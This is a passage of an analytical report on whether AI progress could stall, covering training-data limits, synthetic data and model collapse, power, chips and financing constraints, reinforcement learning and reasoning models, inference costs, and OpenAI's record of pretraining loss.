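Developers can also get more training data by filtering web text less strictly. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and a model of at least 330 million parameters.

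The researchers then deliberately added junk documents to the training data. Documents made of random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models, and documents with their words shuffled usually helped if training went on long enough. Shuffling a sentence about Paris and France destroys its grammar but still leaves the two names together. The researchers suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so. They expect false statements that look like good text to be more damaging, but a small check found few of those in Common Crawl.

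Unfiltered text needs a very large amount of compute to outperform filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed one pass over the 670 million tokens to beat a standard filter, about three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. The estimate extends a trend across a 24,000-fold increase in data, so the figure is less certain than the direction of the result.

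*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) supports the same conclusion at a small scale. Models with 100 million parameters performed better when their training data included somewhat worse text than when it repeated the very best text many times. When the amount of repetition was equal, the better text gave better results. Lower-quality text therefore becomes more useful as compute grows, so a stall in compute would also tighten the limit on data.

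### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that images on the web hold the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. They thought this would not prevent a data shortage for long. A separate 2024 analysis by Epoch AI assumed that an image or a second of video is worth about 22 text tokens, though the plausible range was 2 to 290 tokens per image. With about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, the 22-token assumption adds about 400 trillion tokens.

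Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens of training data will be available in 2030, including images and video and allowing for data quality and repeated passes over the same data. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much text an image or a video is equivalent to in training. A second of video may contain a lot of information but teach a model little about law or mathematics, and Epoch AI says that visual data may be of limited use for reasoning.

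Private text is plentiful, with about a thousand trillion tokens on social platforms and a similar amount in messaging apps. But training on private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy. The text is also spread across competing companies, so no developer could use it all. Villalobos and colleagues also expected social media posts to be worse training data than ordinary web pages.

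### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can already write more text than developers could ever buy. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained on such text can deteriorate, an effect known as model collapse. In the basic experiment, researchers train a model, use it to generate text, train the next model on that text, and repeat. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others in which the output became increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

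When each new model is trained on the previous model's output, rare words tend to disappear while common words survive, so the vocabulary shrinks. Suppose a word makes up one in every million tokens, and each model learns word frequencies from a million tokens written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word, and once it is missing, no later model can bring it back. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

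The calculation also shows how to avoid collapse. If every model also trains on the original human text, the rare word always remains in the training data. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so experiments that replace it completely are weak evidence about normal practice. The remaining risk is that newer web pages contain a growing share of AI-written text that developers cannot easily separate out. Common Crawl pages from before 2023, which Mohri and colleagues used, probably contain little of it.

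Mixing in human text helps prevent collapse by preserving the information in that text, but progress also requires new information from another source. Checking a model's output can provide it, as with DeepSeek's R1, because a developer can train only on the programs or proofs that pass a test. Epoch AI thinks this might also work for research papers or stories, where models can judge quality about as well as people, but in 2024 the evidence outside mathematics and code was mixed.

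Generating synthetic data could take a manageable amount of compute. Epoch AI considers a developer training a new model with ten times the compute of an existing one, using only text from the existing model. It assumes that step-by-step reasoning improves the old model's output as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but that each useful token takes ten times as much compute to produce. If the old model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, the new one has about 3.2N parameters and needs 3.2D tokens. Producing a token normally takes 2N operations, so producing the whole dataset takes 20N × 3.2D, or about 63ND. Training on it takes 6 × 3.2N × 3.2D, or about 60ND. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the total compute. Epoch AI calls this speculative, because in 2024 nobody had shown it working for the pretraining of a leading model.

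Some open training recipes now routinely include synthetic text. The Loopie models, for example, trained in their second stage on a mixture that included synthetic web pages and synthetic reasoning. This supports adding synthetic text to human text, but not replacing human text altogether. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that losing human data would slow progress without stopping it, because models can produce better examples by thinking for longer. It illustrates the slowdown with an assumed 50% increase in the time each step takes.

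### How little data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel compares how much data models and people learn from. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 100,000 and a million times as much. The ability to learn a lot from little data is called sample efficiency. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the developers of self-driving cars have needed vastly more.

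Some people object that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store the terabytes that a model learns in pretraining. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good rules for learning than the knowledge itself. Others point out that children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf get much less of it and are no less intelligent.

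A third objection is that the brain is simply bigger. It has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters, and larger models do learn more from each token. The Chinchilla formula limits how far this can go. In a model with the best balance of size and data, the model term equals β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no model term, so it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

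(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published constants give a factor of about 8.5, and the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 7. Repeated passes over the same text might contribute another factor of up to 15, the highest estimate that Villalobos and colleagues report. Multiplying 8.5 by 15 gives only about 130, and even that is generous because larger models tolerate fewer passes. If the formula holds so far outside the range in which researchers tested it, size alone can't explain the difference.

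This comparison with people is not quite fair, because a leading model learns far more subjects and languages than any person. But Patel points out that models also need a lot of data for each additional skill. Developers employ hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking guides, even for tasks such as converting old documents into tidy Word files. An educated adult can learn a new programming language with far less instruction.

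*But won't we run out of data*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human learning proves much more efficient methods are possible, so a shortage of data would delay progress only until someone invents them. Human learning does prove that such methods are possible, and the same reasoning applies to electricity, since a person runs on about 100 watts. But people were already efficient learners when AI research began, so we can't infer from their example how long the invention will take.

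Patel questions how much the gap in sample efficiency matters commercially. Training is inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. The developer can also collect enough examples of common tasks. The gap matters more in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, which in his view include software engineering. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This plan works only if AI models can do that research while they are still inefficient learners.

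### Power, chips and communication delays

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would mean a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
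| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that the run was feasible, and that power would likely be the first obstacle, followed by chips. By the same figures, the 10^30 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues say unfiltered text requires is about five times more than will be feasible this decade.

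Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two and longer training by a factor of three. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts on average at the time. A developer could spread the run across regions so that no single local grid had to supply it all.

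Money can buy more power, but not immediately. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten. New power plants in the United States were waiting about five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

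The limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of the fast memory itself. Epoch AI expected the output of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The 2030 training run would need the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s. If one company could obtain a fifth of the supply, the industry would have to provide about 100 million.

Communication delays limit how fast a training run can finish, and adding chips cannot remove that limit. A cluster processes a batch of tokens in parallel, adjusts the parameters and only then starts on the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation must also go through the model's layers in order. A run therefore takes at least the number of batches multiplied by the shortest possible time for one batch. Using larger batches reduces their number, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more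 from each one.

Distance between data centres limits the size of training runs less than one might expect. Epoch AI imagined US data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and calculated that synchronising the sites would take 0.11 seconds. In 300 days, they could update the model about 240 million times, enough for a training run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Sending the data through a single network switch would lower the limit to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but developers can install more switches.

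Construction has roughly kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. The record would then be doubling about every ten months, which is slower, but at that pace a single site would still reach 20 million in early 2030.

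The total supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than training compute has. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Unless training runs get longer, training compute can outgrow the total supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about three years. Growth in training compute is therefore likely to slow by about the end of the decade, even if no factory or power station falls behind schedule.

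### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, according to an Epoch AI forecast in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

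The big technology companies can no longer count on paying for this growth out of their cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. All five were still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years. But to keep increasing their spending, they would have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports.

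Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic. Investors agreed to provide much of it when the company's annual revenue was about $9 billion. The largest deal raised $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, the deals rely heavily on suppliers that profit from the expansion, and they have not yet been tested in a downturn.

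The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck, in its account of a panel with executives from three companies that rent out AI computing power. Both views can be right, since smaller companies can borrow less than Google or Broadcom.

Analysts expect spending by the largest cloud companies to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But such forecasts have a poor recent record. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

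Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. At constant spending, each year's purchases would therefore add about 1.4 times as much compute as the previous year's, instead of 2.5 times. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029.

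In a physical shortage, customers want more computing power at the current price and can't get it. If investors had lost interest, we would expect cancelled orders and idle chips instead. In 2026 there was a physical shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries from other companies.

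Shortages can still slow training, because companies use the same machines to serve customers and to train new models. But shortages tend to ease as new plants open, and high prices encourage companies to build those plants. A decision to stop funding could come much faster and without any physical cause, as with the moon programme. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation, alongside shortages of chips or energy, among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below trend.

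Investors might also stop paying for more compute because new models were no longer worth the extra cost. Disappointing progress would then have caused the stall in compute, and a new method that made models more useful could end it. Investors would have a reason to return, and the power stations and data centres they had already paid for would still be there.

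## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are new methods or more scaling

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into long reasoning when models are used. People disagree about whether this is a new method or more scaling. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), its report on the test, concludes that "architecture is everything" and that further progress depends on new ideas. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), treats the same models as a continuation of scaling by other means. Which description fits depends on what counts as a new method.

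### Three tests for a new method

By one test, a training method is new if it uses a different learning signal, meaning the information that determines how the parameters change. The signal is the actual next token in pretraining and a score for a whole answer in reinforcement learning.

Another test is whether the network has a different architecture, meaning that it does a different calculation to turn text into a prediction. The clearest example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says this made a huge difference, but both kinds of language model learned by predicting the next token.

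The third test is whether the returns to compute follow a different curve. If a method always needs a third of the compute that the old one needed for the same result, the curve keeps its shape. The curve is new if that fraction shrinks as compute grows, or if the method reaches results that the old one could not reach with any realistic amount of compute.

Mixture of experts changes the architecture, so that each token uses only part of the model, but keeps the old learning signal. It is less clear whether its returns follow a new curve. They would if the compute saving grew with scale, as it does in Davidson's invented figures. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that a mixture-of-experts model overtook a conventional one while using a sixth as much RL compute. But the mixture-of-experts model was also much larger,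 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on examples of requests and good replies. The model still learns by predicting the next token, so only the data is new. Developers often follow it with RL from human feedback, which uses a new training signal. They train a second model on people's preferences between answers, and that model then supplies the reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Neither step changes the architecture, and there is little sign that either changes the returns to compute. They mostly make the model's existing ability easier to use, though they sometimes make it worse at other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, with a version that had learned from conversational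 examples. The second version followed instructions better, scoring 71.7% against 46.6%, but scored lower on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong US high-school students, with 59.0% against 77.9%.

Reasoning models learn from a new training signal, because RL rewards answers that a program has checked, but their architecture need not be new. DeepSeek's R1 has the same design as the earlier V3, with 671 billion parameters of which about 37 billion are active for each token, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. Reasoning models can also make good use of far more inference compute than earlier models could. In one comparison by Ord, Anthropic's first reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and most of its improvement came from the extra length.

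A tool-using agent sends commands to other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reads the results before continuing. This doesn't require a change to the network, and the learning signal is new only if RL has rewarded the model for completing tasks with tools. Tools can change the returns to scaling with or without this training, because running a program may reveal an error that no amount of reasoning would have found.

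| Method | Learning signal | Architecture | Returns to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Old | New | Possibly new |
| Instruction tuning on examples | Old | Old | Probably old |
| RL from human feedback | New | Old | Probably old |
| Reasoning models | New | Old | New |
| Tool-using agents | New if RL rewards completed tasks | Old | New where outside information matters |

If scaling stalls, the returns test matters most, because it shows whether developers can get more ability from the inputs they still have. The signal test also matters, because it shows what kind of data they need. By both tests, reasoning RL was a new method when it arrived. Giving the same method ten times as much compute, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3, is scaling. ARC Prize was right that the earlier recipe had changed, but R1 shows that a reasoning model doesn't need a new architecture in the strict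 sense.

### How RL teaches a model to reason at length

RL on checkable tasks works roughly as follows:

1. A developer takes a pretrained model and collects problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 16, with its reasoning first and its answer last.
3. A program gives each attempt a mark of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
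4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's mark. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
5. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.
6. The updated model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats.

This procedure can make responses longer without rewarding length directly. A model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps, and one that checks its work can correct a mistake before answering. Attempts that do this are right more often, so training makes them more common. As Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, its average response grew steadily longer, and it began to reconsider its steps and try alternatives. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

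The reward signal in reasoning RL takes little human labour to produce, but it also carries little information. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, while reasoning RL may provide a single right-or-wrong mark for thousands of tokens, most of which had nothing to do with the mistake. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from the same compute.

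### New abilities or more frequent success

If RL only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, pretraining still sets the limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

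A base model, which has had only pretraining, might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average on single attempts is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

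Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

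Later evidence is more mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, the share of problems the models solved at least once in 1,024 attempts usually fell, but it rose on a planning task called BoxNet, where the base models rarely succeeded. The Qwen model's success rate on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

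After RL, the average number of strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the responses after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster binary search.

That doesn't prove that RL invented these strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that RL can widen coverage just by making rare strategies more common. The difference between inventing a strategy and making a rare one common matters less in practice than it seems to, because a strategy that turns up once in a million attempts is useless to someone who can make only ten. It matters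 more if scaling stalls, because RL needs an occasional success to learn from, and pretraining has to supply the first one.

### How models spend inference compute

A model can use extra inference compute to write longer reasoning. It can also make many separate attempts and return either the most common answer or the one that a checker, such as a set of tests or another model, scores highest.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed the effect of all of these in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of that year's AIME problems, while o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

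Voting helps only if the right answer is also the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. A good checker can still find the right one. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points when it chose 50 submissions per problem from many candidates. OpenAI estimates that random choices would have scored 156. When the model was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it didn't have to choose among candidates, because the contest's own tests checked them, and it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

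The early o3 results showed how expensive longer reasoning could become. On ARC Prize's puzzles, the best GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. A preview of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At later prices for a similar model, each puzzle would cost about $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, compared with about $5 for a person. The preview's scores were not a reliable guide to what an ordinary user could expect, because OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's public puzzles and released a different version of o3 in 2025.

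### The faster trend after reasoning models

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in three of four metrics around the time reasoning models arrived. The three were its own general capability index, the time horizons that METR measures, and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and compared how well each predicted scores over the following six months. Across the three metrics, a pair of straight lines described the scores best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

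The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. Another possible explanation is that the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a real break could be hard to detect.

The three metrics that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. We would expect reasoning RL to help most there, so the pattern supports the view that it changed the returns to compute. The pattern doesn't show that work that is hard to check sped up too, and it can't separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute, because developers increased both within the same few months.

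### Ord's case for a one-time gain

Ord argues that this faster progress took relatively little compute and that developers can't repeat it. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME accuracy against compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for inference and 16 or 17 for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take nearly 10,000 times as much RL compute. The curve for o3 roughly agrees, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising accuracy from 26% to 88%.

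At first, developers could scale up RL without adding much to total training compute because they had used so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In Ord's example, RL grows tenfold from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, which raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, as xAI suggested in July 2025 that it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

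Each jump between early GPT models took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that an equal gain would now take 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute. Developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold by late 2025, which at most doubled the total cost of training, but another millionfold increase is not feasible. He concludes that further gains must come mostly from longer reasoning, which, unlike training, companies have to pay for every time a model is used.

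The weakest part of this argument is the slope. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that it comes from a few points on company charts, and that better RL methods can have much steeper curves. Khatri and colleagues provide the best public evidence on this. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and fitted the results with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

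R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the RL compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a model has made 90% of its gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, though a curve with a ceiling looks worse than Ord's straight line. Using a larger model or allowing longer answers raised the ceiling. In an early recipe, calculating one layer of the network more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some levelling off is inevitable because the score can't exceed 100%. So each RL run gives a limited gain, but developers can begin a new curve with a better model, a better recipe or harder tasks.

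It is also unclear when RL stopped using little compute compared with pretraining. Ord assumes that o3's RL still used much less. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3's RL used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies could still afford about 30 times more.

### Whether inference costs are sustainable

Ord also claims that record results depend on spending more and more to run the models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he took a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different spending limits and divided the cost by the horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, about the same as a human engineer, for two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the METR trend rests partly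 on unsustainable spending, but he warns that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, probably too high.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disagrees in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, arguing that the cost per task can rise simply because the tasks are longer. If an AI system moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks and its cost per task rises eightfold, it still costs the same fraction of a human wage. Spending becomes unsustainable only if that fraction keeps rising. The post illustrates this with invented curves, and its claim about actual progress in 2025 was an informed guess.

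A follow-up on Redwood's blog tested the guess with METR's records of individual tasks. It estimated the cost of each successful attempt from its token count and compared that with the cost of human work. For tasks near the limit of what each model could do half the time, the leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price, time horizons doubled about every three months, much as they did with no cost limit.

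The two calculations differ so much because Ord used the spending limit, while the follow-up used the actual cost of the runs. A model's 50% time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing that limit by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. For GPT-5, successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

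Redwood's figures are better evidence about the cost of typical use, though they have their own bias. Models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, and a customer also pays for failures. If failures cost as much as successes, a 50% success rate doubles the cost from 3% to 6%, not counting the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Even with that added, the total is far below a human wage. When the analysis included failures, costs rose for some of OpenAI's reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend across models.

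A result also gets cheaper after it first becomes possible. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability drops five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on very hard mathematics problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because the newer model charges more per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

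Redwood's analysis did not measure training costs, so it does not address Ord's point about RL training. But it undermines the idea that developers achieved the recent gains mainly by spending more and more on each hour of work.

### The supply of tasks and checkable answers

RL and longer reasoning would remain available if data stalled, because the model writes its own attempts, but a stall in compute would restrict them along with pretraining. Unlike pretraining, RL also needs a large supply of suitable tasks.

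Such tasks have to be the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score in the group is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 98% of such groups would have no successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems a model could learn most from. It proposes adding outside structure to the training so that the model starts to have some successes. Tasks also become too easy. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, so a model keeps using up its training problems as it improves.

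The other requirement is a reliable way to check answers, which *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". Questions about business strategy, for example, rarely have an objectively right answer. Human preferences can replace a checker, but they require more labour and give a less exact signal.

Developers could avoid the problem if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. Cheng and colleagues found that it doesn't do so reliably. Training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many other tests. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help broadly. These were fairly small models with short training runs, so larger ones may generalise better, but Epoch AI's caveat about mathematics and programming is consistent with these results.

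In May 2025, Redwood Research thought the main limit on scaling RL was the supply of useful training environments, meaning tasks together with the software to run and mark them. It expected companies to catch up soon. How far RL can scale after that depends largely on who builds the environments. If people have to make most of them by hand, RL will grow only as fast as that workforce, but if AI systems can generate good ones, compute becomes the limit again.

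## What happened while OpenAI's pretraining stood still

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, yet the company's models became far more capable. This is the closest thing we have to a natural experiment on the argument from exhaustion, because circumstances rather than researchers held pretraining loss nearly constant while other factors changed.

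### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026 to support a proposal for pacing AI development. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI measured the loss of its base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. It held this code out of training so a model could not do well by memorising it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The table adds the equivalent perplexity and the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model with that loss gives the correct next token.

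| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and dropped below 0.8 later in 2026.

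In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's record of 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, leaving out a further model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast.

The break is more certain than the factor of seven. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier slope also depends heavily on the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A slope of 0.022 a year over the three and a quarter years before the break comes to about 0.07, slightly less than that drop alone. After GPT-4 the trend was close to flat, and any ratio to a slope near zero is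 unstable.

### What improved in the flat years

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, probably on Epoch AI's index. The best scores on that index have risen by 16.6 points a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Ivanov. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

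Much of that gain came from RL and doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Letting the model reason in writing doesn't lower the loss either. According to Techkoll, Kaplan concludes that large-scale RL greatly improved models' capabilities while hardly changing loss, and that much of what makes models capable isn't reflected in loss.

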